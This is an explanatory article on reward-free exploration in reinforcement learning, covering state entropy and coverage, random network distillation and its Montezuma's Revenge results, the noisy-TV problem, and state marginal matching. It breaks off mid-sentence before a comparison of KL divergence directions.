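# Exploring Without a Task Reward: State Coverage, Random Network Distillation and State Marginal Matching

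## What it means to explore without a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Normally a designer defines the task with a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action and learns to accumulate, such as points in a video game or a single bonus for leaving a maze. In reward-free exploration, the designer supplies no such number. Instead, the agent is trained to reach as many different situations as possible, or to spread its time evenly over them.

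Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, ask what an agent could efficiently learn to do without any reward signal. This question matters in practice because the reward in many tasks is zero almost everywhere, so an agent that explores badly never receives a reward to learn from. It also matters because one environment is often used for many tasks. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, argue for learning to explore once and spreading that training effort over all the later tasks. For example, a robot hand that has learned to turn a knob through its whole range doesn't have to relearn this for each new target angle. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, describe exploration as pretraining that collects useful data when no outside reward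 is available.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A state is a description of the environment at one moment, such as the position of a robot in a maze. In each state the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a next state, sometimes partly at random. A transition is one such step, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An episode is a sequence of transitions from a starting state to an end point, after which the environment resets. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that gives each action a probability.

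The standard mathematical model for this problem is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward-free version by removing the reward, which leaves a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states.

When there is a task reward, the agent maximises its return, the sum of future rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually shrinks each reward according to its delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 after 15 steps but only 0.84 after 17, and the agent prefers the shorter route. The quantity 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so a γ of 0.99 corresponds to an average length of about 100 steps.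 Discounting still matters without a task reward, because many exploration methods have the agent compute its own reward, called an intrinsic reward, and maximise the return from it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Many algorithms also keep a replay buffer, a stored record of past transitions, and train on old experience along with new.

### Why random actions rarely get far

The simplest way to explore is to act at random, either all the time or with a small probability ε at each step, as in the common ε-greedy scheme. Murphy calls the weakness of such schemes "dithering", meaning that the agent keeps changing direction.

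An agent that starts at one end of a 100-step corridor and moves forward or back with equal chance needs about 10,000 steps on average to reach the far end. If the environment resets every 200 steps, the agent almost never gets there, because a typical episode ends within 20 cells of the start. A locked door is even harder to get past by chance. If the door opens only after one particular sequence of ten actions, and the agent has four actions to choose from, a random attempt has a 1 in 4¹⁰ chance of opening it, or about one in a million. Until an attempt succeeds, the agent can't visit anything behind the door.

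*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron et al., 2019) includes a test called "deep sea" that isolates this difficulty. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N by N grid and sinks one row at every step, moving either left or right. The action that moves it right varies from cell to cell but never changes over time. Only an agent that goes right at every step reaches the reward at the end of the diagonal, so one wrong step rules out the reward for that episode, whereas in the corridor it only sets the agent back one step. Random actions reach the reward with probability 2⁻ᴺ per episode, or once in 1,024 episodes when N is 10 and once in about 10¹⁵ when N is 50, although the larger grid has only 2,500 cells.

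Osband and colleagues ran three learning agents on grid sizes from 10 to 50, for 10,000 episodes each. Only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for exploration, scaled to the large grids. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) likewise contrasts dithering, which needs exponentially more episodes as N grows, with methods that position the agent for what it can learn later, which need far fewer.

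Random actions can fully explore some environments. In the small gridworlds tested by Yang and colleagues, every method, including random actions, ended with full coverage. They also pooled these results with those from larger mazes and control tasks, leaving out only an eight-dimensional moon-landing task. In the pooled results, a random agent's coverage averaged 0.402 over the course of training, compared with 0.860 for their own method.

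### State marginal, state entropy and coverage

To say how well an agent explores, one needs a description of where it spends its time. The state marginal of a policy is the share of time that the policy spends in each state. For episodes of fixed length T, Lee and colleagues define it as

$$\rho_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}(s_t=s)\right]$$

where π is the policy, s_t is the state at step t, and the indicator **1** equals one when the agent is in state s and zero otherwise. The formula counts the steps in s, divides by the length of the episode, and averages over everything random in the policy and the environment.

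Hazan and colleagues use a version that weights early steps more heavily, the discounted occupancy:

$$d_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. The choice between the two formulas affects how much occupancy distant places can receive. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight and everything after step 300 carries about 5%, so a region 300 steps from the start can never receive more than 5% of the discounted occupancy, however the agent behaves. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni avoid this limit by using the long-run distribution, which the fixed-length version approaches as episodes grow longer.

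State entropy measures how evenly the visits spread over the states:

$$H(\rho_\pi)=-\sum_{s}\rho_\pi(s)\log_2\rho_\pi(s)$$

States with a share of zero add nothing to the entropy. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits and is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which state the agent is in. It is zero for an agent that always stays in one state. For n states, it reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when the agent visits all of them equally often. Some researchers apply the same idea to pairs of state and action. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) does so because some pairs can be harder to learn about than others.

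Coverage is the fraction of states that the agent has visited at least once, regardless of how often it visited each one. When states are continuous, like the angle and speed of a pendulum, researchers divide them into a grid and count the visited cells. Yang and colleagues cut each dimension into 50 bins, which gives 2,500 cells in two dimensions. Eight dimensions would give about 39 trillion, so for their one eight-dimensional task they instead estimate entropy from the distances between neighbouring visits.

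The denominator of state coverage should include only reachable states, which are those some policy can get to from where the agent starts. In a ten-by-ten deep sea grid, the agent cannot move right faster than it moves down, so only 55 of the 100 cells are reachable. If the denominator included all 100, a perfect explorer would score 55%.

An example with four states, A to D, shows how far the measures can diverge.

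| Share of time in A, B, C, D | Coverage | State entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 100% | 2 bits |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 100% | about 0.24 bits |
| one third each in A, B and C, none in D | 75% | about 1.58 bits |

For the second row, the entropy is −0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits. Over 100 steps, an agent with these shares can visit every state, which gives it the same coverage as an agent with even shares. But it needs about 100,000 steps to collect 1,000 observations of D, while the even agent needs about 4,000. Coverage and entropy rank the second and third rows in opposite orders. The third agent never visits D, yet its entropy is far higher than that of the second, which visits every state but rarely leaves A.

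Lee and colleagues stress the difference between state entropy and action entropy, which several standard algorithms raise to keep behaviour varied. The random walker in the corridor has the highest possible action entropy in every cell, but it still spends its episodes near the start.

It also matters whether one measures exploration within an episode or across many. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises language-model agents for repeated observations. The penalty provably maximises the number of distinct observations within an episode of given length, but need not maximise entropy across episodes. In the four-state environment, an agent that visits A and then B in every two-step episode never repeats a state within an episode, yet it never sees C or D.

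### Discovered states, stored data and the final policy

A training run offers three different things to measure:

- the discovered states, meaning every state that the agent reached at least once at any time in training;
- the stored data, meaning the distribution of states in the replay buffer, which mixes the visits of all the policies that the agent had along the way;
- the state marginal of the final policy, which one obtains by freezing the policy when training stops and running it afresh.

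The data collected during training can cover the states evenly even when the final policy does not. Suppose that training on the four states lasts 4,000 steps, and that the policy keeps changing, so the agent spends the first thousand steps in A, the next thousand in B, then a thousand in C and a thousand in D. The agent has discovered all four states, and its buffer holds 25% of each, with an entropy of 2 bits. Its final policy stays in D, with an entropy of zero. The run has produced a dataset that covers the states evenly, but not a policy that explores.

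The example is extreme, but the pattern does occur. A bonus for unfamiliar states pushes the agent to move on once a place becomes familiar, and Lee and colleagues argue that methods with such a bonus visit a wide range of states during training without ever learning a single policy that explores. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) make a similar distinction in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* They analyse the policies that maximise an intrinsic reward, and caution that an algorithm's training history may already contain evidence that such a policy does not gather.

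The buffer can also underrepresent the agent's exploration. If a policy learns to spread out only in the last tenth of training, most of the buffer still consists of early steps near the start state. A buffer of limited size may also have discarded states the agent discovered long ago.

### What makes an environment hard to explore

Bottlenecks are the most familiar obstacle. One of the gridworlds of Yang and colleagues has a narrow passage near the agent's starting point, and the agent must get through it to see the rest of the grid. All the methods they tested eventually got through, but the weaker ones had lower entropy because they concentrated their visits in one corner.

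Long action sequences make exploration difficult even without walls. A pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly has to build up momentum by swinging, so the agent repeatedly passes through the same low, slow positions on the way to each rare one. An uneven distribution of visited states is therefore partly due to the pendulum's physics. This was the only environment in which the entropy of Yang and colleagues' own method decreased during training.

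Traps are places the agent can enter but not easily leave. Yang and colleagues built a four-room grid in which the tiles of one room allow movement in only one direction, and any other action leaves the agent where it is. Some tiles elsewhere move the agent at random half the time, so it can enter the room by accident and spend much of the episode there.

Randomness is a separate obstacle because it interrupts long sequences of actions. RiverSwim, a test used in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), is a chain of six states in a river that flows to the left. Swimming left always works, but swimming right works only some of the time, so an agent that always chooses to swim right can still drift back. *EUBRL* (2025) uses two older test problems that separate randomness from awkward structure. In Chain, actions often fail to have their intended effect. Loop is fully predictable, but the arrangement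 of its states makes it hard to explore.

Finally, where the agent starts may limit which states it can reach. In another of Yang and colleagues' grids, the agent starts each episode in one of three sealed rooms, and less often in the third than in the other two. If 10% of episodes start in the third room, the agent can spend at most 10% of its time there under any policy, so a uniform state marginal over three equal rooms is impossible.

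### Three approaches and four disagreements

Random network distillation (RND) gives the agent a bonus for states where a trained network poorly predicts the output of a fixed random network, which suggests that the agent has rarely visited them. State marginal matching (SMM) trains a policy so that the distribution of states it visits, called its state marginal, matches a chosen target, usually the uniform distribution. A third approach records rarely visited states, returns the agent to one of them and explores from there. Its best-known example is Go-Explore.

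These approaches differ on four questions. Does exploration have to produce a policy that explores, or is a good dataset enough? Does the intrinsic reward stay high where visits are few? Which regions of mazes and rooms does each method miss? Is visiting every state equally often the right aim?

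## Rewarding unfamiliar states: random network distillation

One way to encourage exploration is to give the agent an intrinsic reward, usually called an exploration bonus, for reaching states it has rarely visited. Unlike random actions, this lets the agent learn a whole route to an unfamiliar place. In the 100-step corridor, an agent that moves at random soon visits the first 20 cells many times but hardly ever reaches cell 21. If cell 21 carries the highest bonus, reinforcement learning gives it a high value, then gives a slightly lower value to the cell before it, and so on back to the start. The agent then walks straight to cell 21. As it visits that cell more often, the bonus there shrinks, and the highest bonus moves further along the corridor. The agent can therefore resume exploring where the familiar part of the corridor ends, without needing a lucky run of steps to get there.

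A bonus can only guide the agent through states that the agent can tell apart. For example, it won't help with a door that opens after ten particular actions unless the agent can observe partial progress, such as a light that comes on after each correct action.

### Counting visits

In a small environment, the agent can count its visits to each state and receive a bonus that falls as the count n rises. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), who introduced RND in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, mention two such bonuses from earlier work, 1/n and 1/√n. After 100 visits, 1/n is 0.01 and 1/√n is 0.1. After 10,000 visits, they are 0.0001 and 0.01.

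A bonus that shrinks as 1/√n has better theoretical support than one that shrinks as 1/n. When an agent estimates an average from n noisy observations, its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a 1/√n bonus stays proportional to the agent's remaining uncertainty. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan et al., 2016) describes a 2008 algorithm by Strehl and Littman that adds β/√n to the estimated reward of each action, where β is a constant, and comes with a bound on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. It also cites a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm whose bonus stays below β/n can guarantee near-optimal learning. For example, if bad luck makes an action look worse than it is, the estimate may still be off by about 0.1 after 100 tries, but a 1/n bonus would be only 0.01, too small to make the agent try the action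 again. Both results are about learning a rewarded task, so they don't guarantee that the agent covers its environment evenly.

Counting stops working when states almost never recur. Bellemare and colleagues shrink each Atari screen to 42 by 42 grey pixels, and even with eight shades of grey there are 8¹⁷⁶⁴ possible images. One enemy in a new position is enough to produce an image the agent has never seen. Nearly every count is zero, so nearly every state gets the same bonus and the agent has no reason to prefer one direction over another.

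Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they derive from a density model, a model that estimates how often each state is visited. Let ρ(x) be the probability that the model gives to an observation x, and ρ′(x) the probability it gives to x after training on x one more time. If the model simply counted, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the number of visits to x and n is now the total number of observations. Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

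$$\hat N(x)=\frac{\rho(x)\,\bigl(1-\rho'(x)\bigr)}{\rho'(x)-\rho(x)}$$

If seeing x once more raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2, as if the agent had seen x twice in 100 steps. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. Because the model generalises, an observation the agent has never seen can have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles earlier ones.

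Bellemare and colleagues checked this in Freeway, a game in which the player guides a chicken across a road. The chicken alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, then grew roughly in line with the true count but remained only a fraction of it.

They then used a bonus close to 1/√N̂, together with the game's score, to train an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must get through rooms full of traps. Points are so rare in this game that most published agents of the time scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One run consistently scored 6,600 points.

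The quality of pseudo-counts depends on the density model used to compute them. According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), the theory requires that training on an observation never lowers the probability the model assigns to it, and that the model learns more slowly as training goes on. Burda and colleagues add that pseudo-counts are hard to use with many parallel environments. Their method, random network distillation, does not use a density model.

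### How random network distillation works

RND uses two neural networks that each turn an observation into a list of numbers. One is the target network, whose random weights never change. The other is the predictor, which trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output. When the agent arrives in a state s′, its bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs:

$$i(s')=\lVert \hat f(s';\theta)-f(s')\rVert^2$$

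Here f is the target, f̂ the predictor and θ the predictor's weights. The target's output has no meaning of its own. It is useful because it is fixed for each observation, and because the predictor can only learn it by training on that observation or on similar ones. In a room the agent has crossed a thousand times, the predictor has had plenty of practice and the error is small. In a room with a different layout, the error is likely to be large. ("Distillation" is the usual term for training one network to imitate another.)

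In the standard set-up of the 2018 experiments, training went as follows:

1. An agent acting at random takes a small number of steps, which provide initial statistics about the observations.
2. The learning agent plays 128 steps in each of 128 parallel copies of the game. At every step, both networks process the new observation and the program records the bonus.
3. The program rescales the bonuses, computes the returns and updates the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
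4. The predictor trains on a random quarter of the new observations, which lowers the bonus for them and for similar ones.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat 30,000 times, for a total of 1.97 billion game frames.

The predictor trains on only a quarter of the observations so that the bonuses don't fade before the policy has learned to reach the states that earn them. Burda and colleagues first used 32 parallel copies of the environment, and when they moved to 128, they kept the amount of data used to train the predictor the same.

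Normalising both the inputs and the bonus matters a great deal. The target network's weights are frozen, so it cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs as an ordinary network can. If the inputs are badly scaled, its output might barely change from one observation to the next, and the error would carry little information. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract a running mean from each input, divide by a running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They also divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, because raw prediction errors differ between games and change during training. In a 2018 blog post, OpenAI reported that getting such small details right made the difference between an agent that never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge and one that could pass the first level.

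The predictor might learn too well. It can represent the target network, so a sufficiently powerful training algorithm might copy the target exactly. The error would then be zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited.

Burda and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros, which stood for familiar states, and one other digit, which stood for rare ones. They varied the share of the other digit while keeping the total number of images constant. The more examples of that digit the predictor trained on, the lower its error on new images of it. Training on zeros alone did not teach the predictor to copy the target everywhere. But two places in a maze may look nearly the same, while a zero looks quite unlike most other digits. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) analyses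 how the error can also collapse on unfamiliar states.

### The noisy-TV problem

Researchers had used prediction error as a bonus long before RND. Usually the agent predicted its next observation from its current observation and chosen action (forward dynamics), and received the error as its reward. Shortly before the RND paper, Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments using only this error as the reward (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018). The agents did surprisingly well at many of the games. OpenAI reported that the agent discovered 11 levels in Super Mario Bros. because it couldn't predict what a new area would look like.

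But some things stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them. Suppose an agent has to predict the toss of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. After a million tosses, the coin still yields the same bonus, while everything else in the environment has become predictable, so the agent earns the largest bonus by continuing to toss. This is called the "noisy-TV problem", after the standard example of a television showing static.

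*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the difficulty to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The first proposed remedy was to reward a fall in the prediction error, since the error in predicting a coin toss never falls. Burda and colleagues considered that such methods needed too much computation to use at scale. Another remedy was to predict only those features of the environment that the agent can affect. This fails if the agent has a remote control for the television, because the noise then depends on what the agent does.

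In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues distinguish four sources of prediction error:

| Source of the error | Example | With RND |
|---|---|---|
| Few similar observations in training | A room the agent has just entered | Remains, and is the intended signal |
| Randomness in the correct answer | The next toss of a coin | Removed, because the target's output is fixed for each observation |
| Missing information, or a predictor too simple for the problem | Guessing a playing card from its back | Removed, because the predictor sees the same input as the target and can represent the same function |
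| Imperfect training | An optimiser that stops short of the best fit | Remains |

With RND, the agent observes the coin after the toss, and the predictor has to reproduce the target's output for that observation, so the agent no longer has to guess how the coin will land. There are only two possible observations, heads and tails, and the target's output for each is fixed. After enough tosses, the predictor matches both outputs and the bonus disappears.

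RND can still reward an agent for watching television static, so OpenAI's conclusion that it was "immune to the noisy-TV problem" is too strong. The target network is deterministic, so it always gives the same output for the same image. But static produces a new image at every step, and the prediction error on these images only falls once the predictor has learned to match the target's output on static in general.

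Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested RND against noise in MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They added a control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. RND's coverage of 100 cells fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. These figures are uncertain because there were only five runs per condition and the results varied widely between them. The runs also included a few rewards at random places, and freezing the car wasted time whether or not the noise attracted the agent. Even so, the test gives no sign that RND is immune to noise. RND also did poorly without noise, when three other bonuses reached about 90%. With noise, coverage fell most for the method that predicts only what the agent can affect, from 90.9% to 12.8%. It fell only from 76.5% to 67.0% for a new method by Hou and colleagues, which uses the old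 idea of rewarding improvement in prediction.

### Returns that continue after a game over

In most reinforcement learning, the return stops when the episode ends. An agent trained this way expects no further reward after the game ends, so it learns to avoid risky moves, even a jump that might lead to a new room. Burda and colleagues let the intrinsic return continue into the next game, which they call the non-episodic setting. After a failed jump, the agent then loses only the time it takes to get back through familiar rooms, where the bonuses are low.

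This treatment would be a mistake for the game's own score. An agent could collect an easy reward near the start, end the game on purpose and repeat this forever. In runs that use both rewards, therefore, the return from the score stops at a game over and the intrinsic return does not. The agent's network estimates the two returns with separate outputs, called value heads. Since the total return is the sum of the two, so is the total value:

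$$V=V_E+V_I$$

V_E is the expected return from the game's score, and V_I is the expected return from the bonus. Separate heads also allow a different discount factor for each return. Two heads were no better than one when both returns stopped at a game over, so the benefit comes from treating the two rewards differently. An agent that explores without a task reward only has to estimate the return from the bonus.

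### Montezuma's Revenge without the game's reward

In the runs most relevant to reward-free exploration, the agent never received the game's score. The RND agent still consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. Non-episodic agents found more rooms and reached higher scores than episodic ones. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 further increased the number of rooms found. Of the five runs with this setting, one found 21 rooms, and four had a best return of 6,700 points.

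The agent wasn't trained to score points, but it scored them anyway because some of the actions that earn points also open up new places. A key, for instance, is worth points and also opens a door to unfamiliar rooms. Once an action becomes routine, its bonus fades and the agent has no reason to repeat it, so the agent's scores were not consistently high. The figure of 6,700 is a best result, so it shouldn't be compared with other agents' averages.

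Burda and colleagues note that an agent acting at random leaves the first room only once every few million steps, so RND clearly discovers far more rooms than random action does. But the room totals don't measure how evenly the agent spread its time or whether its final policy still explores. Lee and colleagues doubt that the final policy does so when trained with this kind of bonus.

### Runs that also used the game's reward

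RND became well known in 2018 for its scores in a different set of runs, in which the agent received the game's score along with the bonus. Its mean return on Montezuma's Revenge was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and an average human score of 4,753. RND's result was a record for methods that used neither human demonstrations nor the game's internal state, though Go-Explore soon scored far higher.

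The most informative comparison is with a forward-dynamics bonus, which reached only 400. Burda and colleagues changed only the prediction problem and kept the rest of the algorithm, including the random target network. The predictor now had to predict the target's output for the next observation from the current observation and the action. The games used "sticky actions", which gave the game a 25% chance of repeating the previous action and ignoring the new one, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't know whether its next step would take it across. The forward-dynamics agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, where its prediction error never went away. This is an example of the noisy-TV problem, and it is the best evidence in the paper for a deterministic target.

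Larger and longer runs did better. With 1,024 parallel copies of the game, the mean return was about 10,000, and OpenAI reported that each of the nine runs found 20 to 22 rooms. One longer run with 32 copies visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and reached a best return of 17,500.

The results also depended on the discount factors and the random seed. Raising the discount factor for the game's score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance. Raising the discount factor for the bonus made the results worse, although it had helped the agent reach more rooms in the runs without the game's score. Burda and colleagues also found a large discrepancy in results when they repeated one of their best settings with ten new random seeds. They suggest that single choices, such as going left or right from the first room, can decide how a whole run turns out.

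### What the agent could not do

One of the two weaknesses Burda and colleagues describe is that the agent often began to play with dangerous objects once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such moments are rare in the agent's past because they are hard to bring about, so the agent keeps earning a bonus for them. If so, the bonus rewarded rarity as intended, but pursuing it no longer took the agent anywhere new.

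The more serious weakness is long-range planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors closed. Opening an easy door brings an immediate reward, but saving a key brings none until much later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. The agent also has no experience of any bonus in the last room until it has been inside. Burda and colleagues found that the agent only rarely stumbled on the right strategy. They conclude that RND can handle local exploration, such as learning whether to touch or avoid an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long time.

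### A re-test on a fixed budget

The RND paper introduced a new bonus, but it also used a great deal of data and several other techniques. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate what the bonus contributes. They added RND, two kinds of pseudo-count and a forward-dynamics bonus, one at a time, to the same learning agent, Rainbow. Each version trained for 200 million frames, about a tenth of the data in the original RND runs. The baseline was Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration.

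On Montezuma's Revenge, RND averaged 5,199 points and the baseline 780. But the simpler of the two pseudo-count methods, from 2016, reached 5,028, so RND barely improved on it. On six other games known for hard exploration, no bonus gave a visible advantage over ε-greedy. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and hurt about as much in others. In Chopper Command, for example, RND scored 2,675 and the baseline 12,578.

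Ali Taïga and colleagues also checked whether their test was unfair. They tuned RND and one of the pseudo-count methods on five other games instead of Montezuma's Revenge, which did not change the overall result. They also extended training to a billion frames. Scores on the hard games mostly stayed flat, although RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge.

Their scores can be compared with those of Burda and colleagues on the six games that both tested. The two studies used different amounts of data, so it is more useful to compare the columns with and without RND for the same learning agent.

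| Game | PPO | PPO with RND | Rainbow with ε-greedy | Rainbow with RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 780 | 5,199 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,592 | 1,555 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 26,039 | 19,422 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 1,999 | 1,246 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 1,793 | 1,684 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | −5 | −2 |

In Venture and Private Eye, RND greatly improved PPO but either had no effect on Rainbow or made it worse. These games are hard for some learning agents and not for others. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's replay buffer may partly substitute for an exploration bonus. The buffer replays important transitions more often, so the agent can learn from a rare reward without returning to it many times. Montezuma's Revenge is the only game in the table where RND greatly improved both agents.

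The first of three replies to the re-test is that it did not include the full RND method. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), that they used only the bonus and left out other techniques from the RND paper that were "critical to the final performance". They also used a discount factor of 0.99 throughout, whereas Burda and colleagues had found 0.999 much better for the game's score. These differences explain at most some of the gap between 5,199 and 8,152. They don't show that the RND bonus is better than a pseudo-count, because the same techniques might help other bonuses too, as Ali Taïga and colleagues point out.

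A second reply is that RND was designed for very large amounts of experience, so 200 million frames may be too few. The longer runs support this explanation for Montezuma's Revenge but not for the other hard games.

The third reply matters most for exploration without a task reward. The re-test measured game scores, and every agent in it learned from the game's reward. Without that reward, Rainbow with ε-greedy has nothing to learn from and explores only through its small share of random actions. A bonus that adds little to the score could therefore still add a lot to coverage.

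In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) removed the task reward and measured coverage directly. They built every method on soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that on its own explores only by keeping its actions varied. Adding RND improved coverage on a 50 by 50 deep sea grid and on Cheetah, a simulated running robot, but RND failed on a spiral maze. The deep sea result may overstate how well RND works, because the agent's input for each cell bore no resemblance to the inputs for neighbouring cells. Diaz-Bone and colleagues note that almost any random network gives a useful signal of novelty with such inputs. In the spiral, neighbouring positions have similar coordinates even when a wall separates them, so training RND on one side of the wall can lower the bonus on the other.

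## Matching a target distribution: state marginal matching

RND defines a bonus but not how the agent should end up distributing its time, so its definition gives no way to check whether training has succeeded or to work out what policy a longer run would produce. Lee and colleagues make this criticism of intrinsic rewards in general. State marginal matching instead specifies the desired state marginal and trains the agent to match it. Researchers can then measure how far any agent is from that target, including agents trained by other methods, and can prove whether an algorithm gets closer to it. They can also choose a target other than uniform coverage.

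### Maximising state entropy

If the goal is to visit all states evenly, the natural objective is state entropy. Hazan and colleagues look for the policy π that maximises H(d_π), where d_π is the discounted state occupancy. This entropy is not a concave function of the policy, so averaging two good policies can produce a worse one, and adjusting the policy in small steps that each raise the entropy may not lead to the best policy.

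Hazan and colleagues prove this with a six-state environment similar to this one. The agent starts at the top of a triangle and moves left or right twice, ending in one of three final states, where it stays. Left-right and right-left both lead to the middle state. One policy goes left first with probability 1/3. After moving left it always goes left again, and after moving right it picks its second move at random. A second policy is the same with left and right swapped. Both policies reach each final state a third of the time, for an entropy of 1.58 bits. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that first moves left or right with equal probability and then repeats its first move three times out of four. It reaches the left, middle and right final states 37.5%, 25% and 37.5% of the time, so the entropy falls to 1.56 bits.

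The loss disappears if the agent picks one of the two policies at random before each episode and follows it throughout. This is a mixture of policies. The state distribution of a mixture is always the average of its members' distributions, which in this case is still even. Since entropy is a concave function of the distribution, an algorithm that works with mixtures can't get stuck at a poor solution. Hazan and colleagues build up such a mixture step by step:

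1. Start with any policy.
2. Run the mixture collected so far and estimate how often it visits each state.
3. Give each state a fixed reward that measures how much the entropy would rise if the agent visited it slightly more often. Apart from a constant, this reward is −log d(s), where d(s) is the state's estimated share.
4. Train a new policy on this reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.
5. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight η, scale down the weights of the others by 1 − η, and return to step 2.

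Suppose an agent spends 97% of its time in state A and 1% each in B, C and D. It can go straight to any state and stay there, and η is 0.2. The reward −log d(s) is 0.03 in A and 4.61 in each of the other states, so the new policy goes to one of those, say B. The mixture now spends 77.6% of its time in A, 20.8% in B and 0.8% each in C and D. Its entropy has risen from 0.24 to 0.87 bits. C and D now have the highest reward, so the next policy goes to one of them.

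The method is a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm from 1956, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of a problem and takes a small step towards that solution. It suits this problem because the return from a fixed reward is a linear function of the state distribution, so any algorithm that can maximise a reward can solve the linear approximation.

For smooth objectives, Hazan and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best value grows roughly as 1/ε and doesn't depend on the number of states. Entropy isn't smooth, because its gradient grows without limit as a state's probability approaches zero. They therefore add a small constant inside the logarithm, which gives a bound that grows with the number of states and with 1/ε². For a grid of 2,500 cells and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 670 million rounds, each with its own reinforcement learning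 run. It shows that the number of rounds grows polynomially, but it is far too loose to predict training time in practice.

Hazan and colleagues ran the algorithm on MountainCar, on a pendulum and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Entropy increased steadily in all three, and the experiments needed only a small number of rounds. They divided the first two environments into grids of 90 and 64 cells. They reduced Ant's 29 state dimensions to seven by keeping its position on the ground and randomly combining the rest. As the mixture grew, Ant reached more distinct positions in the same number of steps. The only baseline was an agent that acted at random, so these tests show that the method works but not that it beats an exploration bonus.

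### From even visits to a chosen target

State marginal matching (SMM) generalises this objective to any target distribution p*. Lee and colleagues train the policy to minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between its state marginal ρ_π and the target:

$$D_{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,p^*)=\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\log\frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{p^*(s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and positive otherwise. Minimising it is the same as maximising the average of log p*(s) over the states the agent visits, plus the state entropy. With a uniform target, log p*(s) is the same for every state, so SMM becomes entropy maximisation.

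With any other target, both terms are necessary. Suppose the target is 40% for A and 20% each for B, C and D. An agent rewarded only with log p*(s) would spend all its time in A, the most probable state. The entropy term makes it visit the other states too.

A designer can choose the target distribution based on what they already know about later tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest giving dangerous states a low probability, or learning the target from human preferences.

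The direction of the divergence matters. Hazan and colleagues used the reverse, D_KL(p* ‖ ρ_π), in their experiments and mention that it may push harder for uniform coverage. For a uniform target over four states, the two directions compare as follows. Values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

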